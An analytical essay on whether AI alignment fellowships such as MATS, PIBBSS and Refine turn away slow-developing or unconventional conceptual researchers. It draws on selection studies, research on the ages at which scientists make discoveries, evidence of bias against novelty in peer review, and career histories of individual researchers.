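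A lottery near the cutoff also gives no information about applicants far below it. Our mathematics graduate, with three months of reading and no references, might be one of them, as might many other slow developers. Finding them would require admitting people at random from all the rejected applicants. In the example, filling 30 places this way would admit 0.4 capable people on average, and no mentor is likely to agree to that.

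A cheaper design, which needs no lottery, compares the people who just got in with the people who just missed. Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist, proposed it in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026). Near the cutoff, the difference in scores is mostly noise, so the two groups should be similar apart from the program. The comparison can use old applications, provided the program handles consent properly. As the main outcome, she suggests whether applicants are working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision. For conceptual research, that's too early and the wrong measure, because a person can have a safety job without doing valuable theory. A program could run the same comparison later, with judged research as the outcome.

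Lakkaraju and colleagues made use of differences between decision-makers. A lenient judge releases some defendants whom a strict judge would have detained, and their behaviour after release shows how people the strict judge detains might have behaved. Programs could do the same if they assigned applications to reviewers at random and let some reviewers accept more people. This wouldn't work with the current streams, because applicants choose which ones to apply to, so generous and strict mentors may see quite different applicants.

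### Who has tried

No alignment program appears to have measured how many capable applicants it turns away. Thomas-Walters checked 17 AI safety talent programs, including MATS and PIBBSS, and found that none had published a follow-up of rejected applicants, a matched comparison group or a randomised trial. MATS does follow up with its own fellows. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* covers 72 alumni, or 46% of the alumni from its first four programs, and a later survey in 2025 had 123 respondents. MATS acknowledges that people who answer such surveys tend to be the successful ones.

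Ryan Kidd of MATS replied to the audit with several reasons not to randomise admissions. Mentors choose the fellows and volunteer their time, so MATS can't make them take people they don't want. The most important results appear 6 to 18 months after the program, and he thinks AI may reach human-level generality within a few years. These are decent objections to a lottery, but as Thomas-Walters pointed out, they don't apply to looking up what happened to people MATS has already rejected.

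A commenter who rates applicants for ML4Good, which runs short AI safety courses, objected to the near-miss comparison. They argued that most of a course's value comes from its top three or so participants, who were never close to the cutoff. They also couldn't recall anyone from the bottom tenth of those admitted turning out to be among the best. If that's typical, programs may miss few outstanding people just below the cutoff. But this is an impression from courses much shorter than a fellowship, and someone who became outstanding three years later would be hard to notice. ML4Good says it will aim to publish a comparison group for its next cohort.

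Funders and universities outside alignment have studied this question more. *Does the Committee Peer Review Select the Best Applicants for Funding?* compares the later publications of applicants the European Molecular Biology Organization funded with those of applicants it turned down. The funded group did better on average. That could be because the committee chose well, but the study couldn't rule out that the funding itself helped people publish.

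Comparing applicants just above and just below an admissions cutoff can show how much a place itself helps, given enough people. *Marginal Returns to Public Universities* (2025) did this for the 35 public universities in Texas. Applicants who barely got in were 12 percentage points more likely to ever earn a bachelor's degree than those who barely didn't, and they eventually earned 8% more. So some of the applicants who just missed would have done better with a place. This comparison would be harder to make for alignment programs, because they have far fewer applicants and a good idea about trust between learning processes is much harder to count than a degree.

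One grant funder has estimated how often it rejects capable applicants. *Supporting grant reviewers through the scientometric ranking of applicants* counted a rejection as a mistake if the applicant's h-index, a measure based on citations to their papers, was above the median for the field. By that standard, the error rate was 25.5% in 2017–2019 and 23.7% in 2020–2021, after the funder gave reviewers a tool that ranked applicants by their publication record. An alignment program could calculate the same figure within a week, but it would be misleading because a slow developer with no papers has an h-index of zero, so the method would count rejecting her as a correct decision.

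## Does ability for original theoretical work show late?

The complaint that short programs miss researchers who develop slowly assumes that a fair number of strong theorists look ordinary in their first months. Nobody seems to have followed a group of conceptual alignment researchers from their first week, so most of the evidence comes from other fields. Much of it measures how old people were when they succeeded rather than how long they had been working on the problem.

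### Early stars and later stars

*Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 19 datasets covering 34,839 adults who had reached the top of their fields internationally, including Nobel laureates in the sciences, Olympic athletes, opera composers and leading chess players. One of its main questions was whether people who excel when young are the same people who excel at their peak.

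Athletes who compete internationally as juniors and those who do so as adults are mostly different people. Of the junior internationals, 82% never competed internationally as adults, and 72% of the adult internationals hadn't done so as juniors. Güllich and colleagues combine the two figures by calculating what share of the people in either group were in both. For every 100 junior internationals, 18 also competed internationally as adults. Those 18 are 28% of the adult internationals, so there are about 64 adult internationals. The two groups together contain about 146 people, of whom 18, or about 12%, were in both, which is why the review describes the groups as nearly 90% different. It gives similar figures for the world's top ten chess players under 14 and the adult top ten, and for top school pupils and top university students.

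This way of counting makes early performance look less informative than it is. One comparison in the review is between the top 1% of children on cognitive tests and the top 5% of adult earners, who were 99% different people. But there are five times as many people in the second group, so even if every one of those children had become a top earner, the groups would still have been 80% different. (The real overlap is about what you'd expect from chance, but a high salary is a poor measure of ability at original work.)

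Güllich and colleagues also report that the odds of reaching international level as an adult were about 49 times as high for junior internationals as for other young athletes. If 18% of junior internationals reach that level, then about 1 in 225 other young athletes would, although the 18% and the odds ratio come from partly different samples. A sports academy that admitted 100 junior internationals would therefore end up with about 18 adult internationals. If it admitted 100 other young athletes at random, it would probably end up with one or none.

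The academy would still miss most future internationals, because far more young athletes are outside the junior squads than in them. The invented program in the previous section had the same problem.

Güllich and colleagues conclude that early top performance "is not a sensible selection criterion" for finding people who could become world-class. It's hard to agree without a better criterion. They suggest instead looking for people who are above average early on but not at the top, and who have put serious time into other disciplines. That describes a great many young people, very few of whom can reach the top.

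### Is a slow start a good sign?

The review also makes the stronger claim that among the very best adults, those who went furthest started out worse than those who finished just behind them. In physics and chemistry, 330 Nobel laureates ranked lower on citations early in their careers than 1,595 nominees who never won. German laureates were less likely than winners of the country's top national science award to have held a scholarship as students, and they took longer to become full professors. Chess players who had ranked in the world's top three were on average 48 rating points stronger at their peak than those who had ranked fourth to tenth, but 62 points weaker at age 14. The chess comparison involved only 24 players.

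If this held for alignment theorists, short programs would lose the best people at a higher rate than the merely good ones. But the pattern may come from how researchers choose whom to study. Michel Nivard, whose reply appears in the Danish blog post *Selektions bias* (2025), argued that early and adult performance are positively correlated in the whole population, and that looking only at elites reverses the correlation. Alex Dimakis made the same criticism in a post that the statistician Andrew Gelman quoted in *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of statistical fallacies*. Dimakis's example is that if actors need either looks or talent to succeed, the two will be negatively correlated among successful actors, even if they are unrelated in everybody else.

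Suppose 100 people start doing research, and a good first year is a moderately good sign of how well they will do later.

| | Does well later | Does poorly later |
|---|---|---|
| Good first year | 30 | 20 |
| Poor first year | 20 | 30 |

Of the 50 people with a good first year, 60% do well later, compared with 40% of the others. Suppose somebody studies only "notable" researchers, meaning anyone who did well at either stage. This excludes the 30 people who did poorly both times. Among the 70 who remain, 60% of those with a good first year did well later, but so did all 20 of those with a poor first year, because otherwise they would not have been included. In this sample, a poor first year therefore appears to predict later success better than a good one does. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox, or collider bias.

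How much of the review's result this explains depends on how people were selected for each sample. In the example, a good first year was enough to put someone on the list. Something similar could have happened with the Nobel nominees if a strong early reputation helped some scientists get nominated for work that wasn't quite good enough to win. It's harder to see how this would happen in chess, where players were selected by adult ranking alone. If early and adult strength rise together, selecting by adult strength should weaken the link between them but not reverse it.

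Güllich and colleagues argue in their defence that neither the narrow range of ability among elites nor regression to the mean (the tendency of extreme scores to be followed by less extreme ones) would produce a negative relationship. This doesn't address the critics' objection, which is that early success helped people enter the samples.

The preprint *Studying the Best Can Mislead* tests the objection with simulations and long-run data from chess and athletics. It finds that selection alone can weaken or even reverse early predictors among elites, and that the result depends strongly on how narrowly the researchers define "elite". After an anonymous commenter complained, Gelman added a note conceding that the criticism had been unfair to the review's descriptive findings. That concession seems right, since most adult stars weren't early stars, whatever the reason.

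This is a decent reason for alignment programs to expect that many of the best theorists won't stand out early, but very little reason to prefer applicants who start badly. Even the expectation about the best theorists needs some caution, because "early" in the sports and chess data means childhood or the teens, while applicants to alignment programs are mostly adults whose schools and universities have already sorted them several times.

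The review's findings on breadth may be more relevant. Nobel laureates had studied or worked in more outside disciplines than winners of national awards. Güllich and colleagues suggest that people who try several fields are more likely to find one that suits them, and may also become better at learning. If so, a biologist who moves into alignment theory might progress slowly at first and go further later. MATS's scoring for its empirical track, however, marks applicants down for distant experience. Selection could also explain the laureates' breadth, since someone who reaches the top after a long detour may have needed exceptional talent to make up the lost time, in which case the detour itself didn't help.

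### The age at which theorists do their best work

Research on age and discovery suggests that theorists do their best work earlier than experimenters. In *Age Dynamics in Scientific Creativity*, Jones and Weinberg (2011) worked out when 525 Nobel laureates in physics, chemistry and medicine did their prizewinning work. After adjusting for the age at which the laureates finished their degrees, they found that theorists did this work about 4.4 years earlier than experimenters on average.

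The age at which scientists did prize-winning work depended more on the period than on the field. Around 1923, about 31% of prize-winning work in physics came from people aged 30 or under. By the end of the century, almost none of it did in any of the three sciences. Jones and Weinberg link the youth of prize-winning physicists in the 1920s and 1930s to the rise of quantum mechanics, when theory made up an unusually large share of the best work. Leading physics papers of the time also cited more recent research, which suggests that newcomers had less old knowledge to master.

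Werner Heisenberg nearly failed his doctoral exams at 21 because he knew so little classical electromagnetism. Two years later he developed matrix mechanics, the first consistent version of quantum mechanics. He matured very early as a theorist, but his examiners were testing knowledge that his best work didn't require. Another year of preparation might have helped him pass, but a different exam would have been better.

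Conceptual alignment research is young and has little settled theory, so it may resemble physics in the 1920s. If so, a bright newcomer should be able to contribute fairly soon. The comparison is imperfect, because physicists could check Heisenberg's theory against experiments, while a newcomer to alignment has to sort through many competing ways of framing the problem without such tests.

In *Creative Careers*, Weinberg and Galenson (2019) found an even larger gap within economics. They identified the most cited work of each of 31 Nobel laureates and counted features such as proofs, equations and references to particular places or industries to rank the laureates from most "conceptual" to most "experimental". Harry Markowitz ranked as the most conceptual and Douglass North as the most experimental. In their model, the most conceptual laureate was most likely to publish his single best work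 at about 25, and the most experimental in his mid-fifties.

The figure of 25 comes from the far end of a curve fitted to only 31 people, so it's best not to take it too literally. A simpler calculation in the same paper gives an average age of 31 or 32 for the most conceptual work and 53 or 54 for the most experimental. When Weinberg and Galenson used other scholars' dates for the laureates' most important work, the gap fell from over 20 years to between 10 and 13, but the conceptual work still came earlier.

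### Two meanings of "conceptual"

Weinberg and Galenson call economists "conceptual" if they work deductively, posing a precise problem and solving it from assumptions. "Experimental" economists have a broad or vague goal and reach it gradually by trial and error, though they may never run an experiment.

Conceptual alignment research includes both kinds of work. One question it studies, for example, is when one learning process should trust another. A researcher who extends a known theorem about trust is working deductively, and Weinberg and Galenson would probably classify her as conceptual. A researcher who tries one definition of trust after another, finding out what each wrongly allows, has a lot in common with their experimental economists, because her goal is vague at first and she learns mostly from failed attempts.

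Their index couldn't really classify her. It identifies experimental work by its references to specific places, periods and industries, and an essay on trust might have neither these nor equations. So the economists' results may be a fair guide to when people get good at proving theorems, but they're a poor guide to when people get good at choosing what to prove. Weinberg and Galenson quote the political philosopher Michael Sandel, who said that in historical and philosophical work people often do their best work in their fifties, sixties or beyond. Sandel said this in an argument about hiring at Harvard and offered no data for it.

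### Late in life and slow to start

We can infer little about a researcher's first year from either set of findings. People can develop slowly at any age. A 22-year-old might struggle for three years and then produce her best work at 25. She would count as an early peaker in the economists' data, but a program that assessed her at week ten would have judged her a failure. A 50-year-old who changes fields might impress colleagues within a month.

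Weinberg and Galenson also start counting the economists' careers late, at the doctorate or at the first cited publication if that came earlier. Their model gives the most conceptual laureate a 15% chance of an exceptionally important work in the first year of his career, but that year usually comes after several years of graduate study. Paul Samuelson's most cited book grew out of his dissertation, and he said his graduate classes had inspired it. These data don't show whether a supervisor could have picked him out after ten weeks.

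The age research is evidence against the idea that theorists generally need decades of experience. If good conceptual researchers take a while to show their ability, the delay could well be months or a few years, which is short enough for somebody to fund.

### A mathematician whom most graduate schools rejected

June Huh won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in 2022. Quanta Magazine (2022) reports that he dropped out of high school to become a poet and had no wish to be a mathematician when he was younger. Near the end of his undergraduate degree, he attended a class taught by Heisuke Hironaka, another Fields medallist. According to The Daily Princetonian (2022), Huh hoped to write an article about Hironaka. He then took a master's degree in mathematics in Seoul and spent much more time with Hironaka.

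In 2009 Huh applied to about a dozen American graduate schools. Quanta Magazine's *A Path Less Taken to the Peak of the Math World* reports that he hadn't majored in mathematics, had taken few graduate-level classes and hadn't done especially well in them. His application rested largely on a recommendation from Hironaka, and every school except the University of Illinois turned him down.

At Illinois, Huh proved Read's 1968 conjecture, which had been open for more than 40 years (University of Illinois, 2022). The conjecture concerns the number of ways to colour a network so that no two connected points share a colour. The MacArthur Foundation notes that he used methods from algebraic geometry, which was surprising because mathematicians had long considered the problem part of combinatorics. Huh moved to Michigan in 2011, so he found the proof within about two years of starting his doctorate.

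Huh came to mathematics late but progressed quickly once he started. The schools that rejected him were judging his record, which he'd had little time to build. Hironaka had watched him think over a long period and judged him much more accurately. This supports giving weight to the opinion of someone who has watched an applicant work, although few applicants will have had that much attention from a Fields medallist.

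Huh's case proves that experienced selectors can miss an outstanding theorist. It doesn't show how often they do, because we don't know how many other people applied with thin records and one glowing letter. If there were ten, and three of them would have become excellent mathematicians, the committees were wasting talent. But if Huh was the only one among a thousand, rejecting people like him was a reasonable policy, even though it led to a serious mistake in his case.

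We know about Huh only because he got in somewhere, as with the established alignment researchers who told LawrenceC about being rejected. If Illinois had turned him down too, he might have become a science journalist.

### How long alignment researchers took

Steven Byrnes, known for his work on the safety of brain-like AI, says he decided around March 2019 that alignment would be his next intense hobby, the fourth of his life. He had no great qualifications and knew little about the field. He aimed to get good enough to leave helpful comments on other people's blog posts.

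He began by writing a talk that summarised the field for beginners, which he gave once. Then he blogged about some original ideas, but they turned out to be bad. He wrote about different ideas in his free time for about a year. Around June 2020 he started looking for funding to do research full-time. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to individuals, rejected him and told him what was missing from his application. Somebody passed the application on, and a few months later another funder offered him a grant.

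Ten weeks after he started, Byrnes would probably have had a beginners' talk and perhaps some of the bad ideas to show. A reviewer who saw only those might well have let him go. After fifteen months, he had done enough work for one funder to support him, though another still turned him down. His case fits the critics' description of a slow developer about as closely as a single case can.

But Byrnes had a full-time job and children, so fifteen months overstates how much time he spent on alignment. If he spent ten hours a week on it, he had put in about 650 hours by June 2020, or roughly 16 full-time weeks. At twenty hours a week, it would be 32 weeks. A ten-week fellowship provides about 400 hours, so on the lower guess he needed only around six weeks more than a fellow gets. Hours may not be the right measure, though. Some of what he needed may have been time for other people to explain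 why his first ideas were wrong, and a program can't shorten that by having fellows work longer days.

John Wentworth's history has a similar complication. By his own account, he had already written a fair amount on the forum LessWrong and researched some problems about agency before he quit his job. His development therefore took longer than the year between quitting and getting his first grant, and much of it happened while he was earning a salary elsewhere.

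Both men eventually succeeded, which is largely why people read their accounts. Someone who spends two years on alignment theory and produces nothing useful has little reason to write about it, and few people would share the post if he did. Suppose 100 people each study alignment theory in the evenings for eighteen months. Ten do something valuable, and eight of those describe how they did it. Of the other 90, only two write anything. A newcomer who reads all ten accounts will see that 80% of the writers succeeded, even though only 10% of the original 100 did.

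Published histories also leave out people who would have succeeded if they'd kept going. Byrnes found his hobbies exhausting alongside a job and children, and plenty of people would have stopped sooner. Someone who needs four years of spare-time work to produce a good idea, but gives up after two, will never write an account of a four-year apprenticeship. Published histories therefore make success look more likely than it is, and probably quicker too.

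The senior researcher's list of 60 junior people, described in the previous section, is more useful here because it includes people who faded as well as people who improved, and the two groups roughly cancelled out. A mentor who remembers only the unpromising newcomer who became excellent is overlooking the early favourites who faded.

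## Do selectors turn away people who think unusually?

Even an applicant who develops quickly can look unpromising to a selector who sees the problem differently. MATS's selection process carries this risk because, as Ryan Kidd (2024) wrote in *Why I funded PIBBSS*, it chooses people to fit established mentors' preferences rather than for their original research ideas.

### Ability and fit

Suppose a mentor studies when one learning process should trust another, and one applicant is an economist who thinks this is the wrong question. She argues that AI systems will mostly deal with each other through rules and contracts, so researchers should study which agreements survive when some parties cheat. The mentor scores applicants out of 10 for ability and out of 10 for fit with the project. The economist gets 9 and 2, for a total of 11. The place goes to another applicant, who gets 7 and 8, for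 a total of 15.

The mentor's choice is reasonable. She can spot a mistake in a proof about trust within minutes, but she would need weeks to learn the economist's framework and might never have useful advice. Under this mentor, the economist could well produce less than her rival despite being more able. The economist is a false negative only if another mentor or funder could realistically have supported her.

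The economist is an unusual thinker rather than a slow developer, so another year with the same mentor probably wouldn't help her. A program could test which problem its rejected applicants have. If reviewers from another school of thought rate them much higher, the problem is fit. If the original reviewers rate them much higher a year later because of their new work, the problem is slow development.

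Selectors can also be wrong about what the work requires. Conjecture complained in 2022 that both candidates and the people running programs believed a conceptual researcher must know all the previous literature, master mathematics and philosophy, or have a background in machine learning. It thought a lot of good conceptual work used only basic mathematics and philosophy. If that's right, some selectors are rejecting people for lacking skills the work doesn't require.

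Mentors often welcome a different perspective once they are working with someone. After its first fellowship in 2022, PIBBSS surveyed its mentors, and 8 of the 10 who replied said the program had been at least as good a use of their time as what they would otherwise have done. They mentioned new perspectives from their fellows as one of the benefits. But these mentors had signed up for a program built around other disciplines.

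### How experts score novel proposals

The most relevant experiment comes from an American medical school, where Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues redesigned a real grant competition for research on hormone-related diseases (*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, 2016). The competition attracted 150 proposals, averaging about six pages. 142 of the school's own researchers each scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact, giving 2,130 scores. They didn't know who had written a proposal or who else was scoring it.

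Boudreau and colleagues measured each proposal's novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the published literature. A librarian had tagged the proposals with standard medical keywords. The expected score was 2.67 points lower for the most novel proposal than for the least novel. The average score was 5.7, so a drop that large would be enough to make most proposals fail. The estimate uses the 689 scores for which the researchers could adjust for the author's publication record as well as the proposal's topic and length.

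Scores rose with novelty at first, and most of the penalty fell on the most novel fifth of proposals. Applicants to alignment programs who think in mildly unusual ways may therefore have little to worry about.

Boudreau and colleagues also found that evaluators gave *lower* scores to proposals close to their own expertise, which doesn't fit well with the story about the economist. The difference between the closest and most distant evaluators was about one point, and because evaluators were assigned at random, closeness itself must have caused it. Boudreau and colleagues attribute this to experts noticing more flaws in work they know well. If alignment mentors behaved the same way, they would be harshest on applicants who proposed to work on the mentors' own topics.

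However, unlike these evaluators, a mentor is choosing someone to help with her own project, so she has a reason to prefer people close to it. Boudreau and colleagues also discuss an earlier study by Li of grant committees at the US National Institutes of Health, where applicants who cited committee members were *more* likely to win funding. Those committees knew the applicants' names and discussed them openly, which is closer to how a mentor chooses. Li also found that the committees' decisions tracked a citation-based measure of quality more closely for these applicants than for others. So familiarity may improve judgement as well as lead to favouritism, and mentors may be worse at judging the quality of people whose approach they don't share.

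Very novel proposals may also score lower because they really are worse on average. Boudreau and colleagues couldn't rule this out, since they could assign evaluators at random but not novelty. They doubt it is the whole explanation, because you might expect experts to disagree more about novel ideas if those ideas are gambles, yet the scores for novel proposals were no more spread out than the rest. If evaluators all misread novel work in the same way, averaging the scores of more evaluators won't help.

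### Novel papers take longer to catch on

The grant experiment can't show whether the experts were wrong, because nobody knows what the rejected proposals would have achieved. Published papers have a later record, though an imperfect one. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against novelty in science*, followed 1,056,936 research articles from 2001 for 14 years. They counted a paper as novel if it cited journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave more weight to combinations of journals from distant areas. Only 11% of papers made any new combination. They called a paper "highly novel" if its novelty score was in the top 1% of its field.

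Highly novel papers had 40% higher odds than comparable ordinary papers of being among the most cited 1% in their field and year. But they were less likely to be among the most cited in the first three years, and gained an advantage only from the fourth. Moderately novel papers had a clear advantage only after at least nine years. Highly novel papers also appeared in journals whose impact factor (a measure of how often other papers cite a journal) was 18% lower on average.

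Reviewers had already accepted these papers for publication, whereas a fellow in week ten has a rough draft at best. If highly novel work takes four years to gain a citation advantage, early reception is a poor guide to the value of an unusual idea. But some of the delay is the time other researchers take to write their own papers, so it doesn't mean that every expert failed to see the value for four years.

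The 40% figure is a relative increase. If 10 in 1,000 ordinary papers became big hits, about 14 in 1,000 highly novel papers would. The results for novel papers were also more variable. If the comparison carries over to proposals, a selector who took every strange one would get slightly more outstanding work, but most of the work still wouldn't be outstanding.

Wang and colleagues found that novel papers were more likely to become highly cited in other fields, but not necessarily in their own. This suggests that the best judge of an unusual alignment proposal may sometimes be an outsider, such as a game theorist in the economist's case. But an outsider may not know whether the idea helps with alignment.

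### From papers to people

Two studies of European funders suggest that the penalty extends to people as well as proposals, even though a mentor might dislike an applicant's proposal and still see that she is able. This matters for alignment programs because they choose people.

The European Research Council set out in 2007 to fund pioneering, high-risk research. *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* (Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, 2025) found that applicants with a history of highly novel work were less likely to win its grants. This disadvantage was larger for early-career applicants and those outside the top institutions, and it held even among applicants with excellent publications. According to the news outlet Science|Business, overloaded panels had been taking shortcuts. Alignment mentors with hundreds of applications and few hours are under much the same temptation to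 do so.

Applicants whom the council rejected went on to do less research that was highly novel. Veugelers and colleagues cautiously suggest that these applicants had learned that novelty isn't rewarded. After two rejections, the economist might likewise give up her own idea and apply with a safe proposal about trust between learning processes.

Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin (2019), in *Does it pay to do novel science?*, studied applications to a large Swiss national scheme for groundbreaking collaborative work. Their account in Research Professional News reports 255 applications from 775 applicants between 2008 and 2012, with 114 applications funded. Scientists who had published at least one novel article got lower ratings and less funding, but they were more likely to apply than other scientists. That counts against the worry that unusual thinkers rule themselves out, though established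 scientists are presumably more confident than newcomers to alignment.

All of these researchers measured novelty by counting new combinations of keywords or journals. The economist's proposal would probably count as novel by that standard. A philosopher's proposal wouldn't if she cited the same ten alignment posts as everyone else and concluded that they all share a mistaken assumption, even though a mentor might find her view harder to accept. Medical and scientific reviewers could also look at preliminary data or a long publication record, which most newcomers to conceptual alignment don't have. It's reasonable to expect alignment programs to penalize very unusual applicants somewhat, but we can't estimate how much from these studies.

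### Refine

Refine, Conjecture's three-month incubator, was specifically for people with unusual ideas. It ran in 2022 with funding from the Long-Term Future Fund, and aimed to produce conceptual researchers with their own radically different agendas. Adam Shimi, who ran it, wanted more people like John Wentworth, Paul Christiano and Steven Byrnes, who had each developed a distinctive approach to alignment.

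The program ranked resourcefulness first, unusual ideas second, and understanding of alignment last, nearly reversing the usual selection criteria. While recruiting, Shimi warned that experience in alignment could even be a problem if it came with fixed ideas about the subject. The program began with two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on how alignment researchers know what they know. Participants then spent ten weeks proposing ideas, getting feedback, and dropping or developing each one.

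Conjecture chose five people: Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Chin Ze Shen, Tamsin Leake, Linda Linsefors and Paul Bricman. Four came from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia. Two were already deeply involved in alignment, two had thought about it a lot on their own, and one was fairly new to it. The group therefore differed less from the existing field than the criteria might suggest.

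In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), written a few weeks after the program ended, Shimi scored the results 0 out of 5 against the original aim. Without naming them, he reported that two participants were pursuing their own research ideas, though these weren't radically different from established approaches. One was still working out an idea, one had found a neglected opportunity to help build the field, and one wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly.

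Refine did have other benefits. Its five participants wrote about 25 posts for the Alignment Forum, where researchers share technical work, and all said they would highly recommend the program. Several established researchers thought the participants had come to understand the alignment problem deeply. Shimi acknowledged, though, that some feedback was negative and that some participants had worked in alignment before the program.

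Shimi thought that Refine had failed partly because of where it advertised. It used websites and chat groups popular with effective altruists and rationalists, two overlapping communities where interest in AI risk is common, so it attracted similar people. He saw no chance of recruiting a linguist or a sociologist that way. In the same year, PIBBSS made much more effort to recruit from other disciplines. Its 20 fellows included about five philosophers and four neuroscientists, but it still struggled to attract people from legal and political theory.

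He also thought he should have given more weight to certain traits when choosing participants. To start independent conceptual research straight after the program, a participant needed to want to do it immediately, cope with the emotional and material strain, generate ideas, and learn from mistakes. Most of the five did well on these, but each needed to improve on at least one.

His last explanation was the teaching, which in hindsight he thought should have included more explicit exercises, early practice at finding holes in ideas about alignment, and a broad tour of existing research. These changes would have saved the mentor a lot of effort in translating participants' ideas into terms relevant to alignment. They also partly conflict with the reason for starting Refine, which was that learning the field from its current researchers makes people think like them. A broad tour may have less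 of this effect than an apprenticeship with one mentor. But if unusual thinkers need to learn a lot of standard material before their ideas become useful, the reasoning behind Refine was at least incomplete.

Shimi later doubted the aim itself. He argued that creating new researchers leaves the hard question of what would solve alignment to the next generation. That could make sense if there were plenty of time or if he had no ideas of his own, but he had a research plan and thought he was worse at running programs than most people who did it. These are good reasons for him to stop running Refine, but they are fairly weak evidence that the field doesn't need unusual researchers. When a commenter asked what MATS would fail to cover without Refine, he said the gap would mainly be in reaching people with very different backgrounds.

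### What the five did next

Three months was too short to judge whether Refine had met its aim. Byrnes, a researcher Shimi took as a model, would probably have scored zero after his first three months. The original plan was also more modest than the aim, since participants only needed to finish Refine with an idea that deserved another six months of work.

Leake's later work is the strongest case for revising that result. In spring 2023, about half a year after Refine, she co-founded Orthogonal, a nonprofit for agent foundations. Its main agenda was QACI (question-answer counterfactual interval), which it developed in a long series of posts. QACI aims to give an AI a mathematically defined goal that depends on what a person would have answered if asked a different question. Shimi might not call this radically different, since agent foundations already existed as a field, but it is a distinct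 research agenda with its own name and organisation.

Of the others, Gietelink Oldenziel had joined the core team of Timaeus, which studies how neural networks develop during training, by October 2023. He was still publishing on alignment in October 2026, and he now also announces Iliad's programs. Linsefors has studied how neural networks fit many computations into the same neurons, and has worked on AI Safety Camp, another program for newcomers. Bricman later proposed Hashmarks, a way to test AI systems on dangerous knowledge without publishing the answers.

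Chin moved into governance. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Chin Ze Shen*, he is a founding member of the AI Standards Lab, which turns research into text for technical standards. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) proposes more structured ways to describe how AI could cause a catastrophe. At Refine he had explored what AI safety could learn from engineering safety, so the program may have helped him find his subject even though he didn't become a conceptual alignment researcher.

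A generous judge might now score Refine at 1 out of 5, or perhaps 2 if helping to build Timaeus counts. It's hard to know how much credit the program deserves, because at least two participants were already deeply involved in the field and might have done the same without it.

Five people are also too few to learn much about the method from. If each participant had a 20% chance of developing a radically different agenda, which would be an excellent rate for this goal, a cohort of five would still produce none about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). So even Shimi's original score isn't good evidence that such programs fail. And since Refine recruited largely from the usual communities, we can learn very little from it about the unusual people those communities never reach.

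### Would PIBBSS admit Darwin?

PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, is the other program that tries hardest to attract people with different views of the problem. Kidd gave it $25,000 in 2024 because he thought it supported speculative basic research that other institutions neglected. He also thought it could help develop Connectors, who he thinks need longer than MATS gives them. But he urged it to "embrace the weird" because he worried it was moving towards mainstream interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks.

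Lucas Teixeira, PIBBSS's research director at the time, replied that new conceptual frameworks were still its central focus. But he preferred research that gets immediate feedback from today's deep learning systems over the traditional path from philosophy to mathematics to engineering. Adam Scholl, another commenter, agreed that most work that founded new fields had involved some contact with evidence, but said this contact was often of a kind scientists of the day wouldn't have recognised. He doubted that Darwin, Carnot or Shannon would have described their work as depending on quick feedback from existing systems, and asked whether PIBBSS would admit people like them.

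Teixeira said he would be surprised if Carnot, who founded the theory of heat engines, or Shannon, who founded information theory, hadn't benefited from the practical technology of their time. He objected mainly to the view that people must spend long stretches on philosophy before they do any empirical work.

Of Scholl's three examples, Shannon would probably have got in anywhere, since his master's thesis on switching circuits made his name in his early twenties. Quick feedback would have been a poor test for the other two. Carnot did have steam engines to study, as Teixeira suggested, but he reasoned about an ideal engine that nobody could build, and few people took notice for about a decade. Darwin waited about twenty years to publish natural selection after working it out.

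Nora Ammann, who co-founded PIBBSS and led it until that June, gave a stronger argument for empirical feedback in the same discussion. She had seen many intriguing theoretical projects fail because nothing forced the researchers to make their abstract ideas concrete. She didn't want to exclude projects that had no contact with experiments yet, but thought that making such contact would be a large part of their progress. A preference for empirical feedback probably prevents many false positives. But conceptual alignment research in the strict sense offers little experimental feedback, so a selector who applies the preference firmly will miss some good theorists.

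Teixeira said his personal preferences had more influence on PIBBSS's affiliate program, which was for people with a proven research record, than on the summer fellowship. The fellowship deliberately took more risks and used a selection committee, but mentors made the final decisions. A modern Carnot would therefore still face the problem of fit, because he would need a mentor who wanted to work with him.

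### How Principles of Intelligence chooses people now

In 2024, alumni, mentors and others who knew the PIBBSS fellowship well read applicants' CVs and letters, then their research proposals. Interviews and matching with mentors came last. As more people applied, PIBBSS raised its standard so that about the same number passed the first stage. One mentor pointed out that a program that takes the top tenth of applicants by competence is unlikely to also get the top tenth by diversity of intellectual background.

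Interviewers now help applicants find a project and a mentor. This should suit the economist, because they can look for a mentor who likes her approach before anyone rejects her for poor fit. Her level of experience could still count against her. After its first year, PIBBSS became less willing to take anyone below graduate level, because inexperienced fellows had struggled without more structure. It also decided to push fellows to share results sooner.

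Some of its other programs are narrower. *Research Residency, PIBBSS × Iliad* (2025) advertised six weeks for researchers in mathematics, physics or related fields to develop a proposal. The organisation also collaborated on the Iliad Fellowship in summer 2026. One way to get into that fellowship is to do very well in a month-long course that selects for technical excellence in mathematics, theoretical physics and theoretical computer science. An economist with an unusual theory of contracts would still have a decent chance at the main fellowship if she had a doctorate, but with only a bachelor's degree she would probably struggle to get into any of these programs.

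## Why might a program accept these misses?

A program manager could agree that her selection process turns away some slow and unusual theorists and still decide not to change it. Finding them takes mentors' time, few employers are looking to hire them, and many people who look slow are actually stuck. Even when these theorists succeed, their work may come too late to matter.

### Mentors' time

MATS places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. Most of these mentors probably supervise experiments, since 107 of the 126 people with offers for summer 2026 had applied for the empirical track. Nobody seems to have counted the people who can mentor conceptual work, but there could be a few dozen. AFFINE, a month-long seminar for alignment theorists, listed 19 mentors for its 30 participants, and some of those mentors were there only temporarily.

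John Teichman's report for MATS on its 23 interviews from late 2025 describes the shortage of senior people who can supervise as a major bottleneck, even at organisations that have the money to hire. Each of them can mentor only so many juniors before the mentoring gets worse. Most presumably have their own research to do, and a MATS theory fellow usually gets about an hour a week alone with a mentor.

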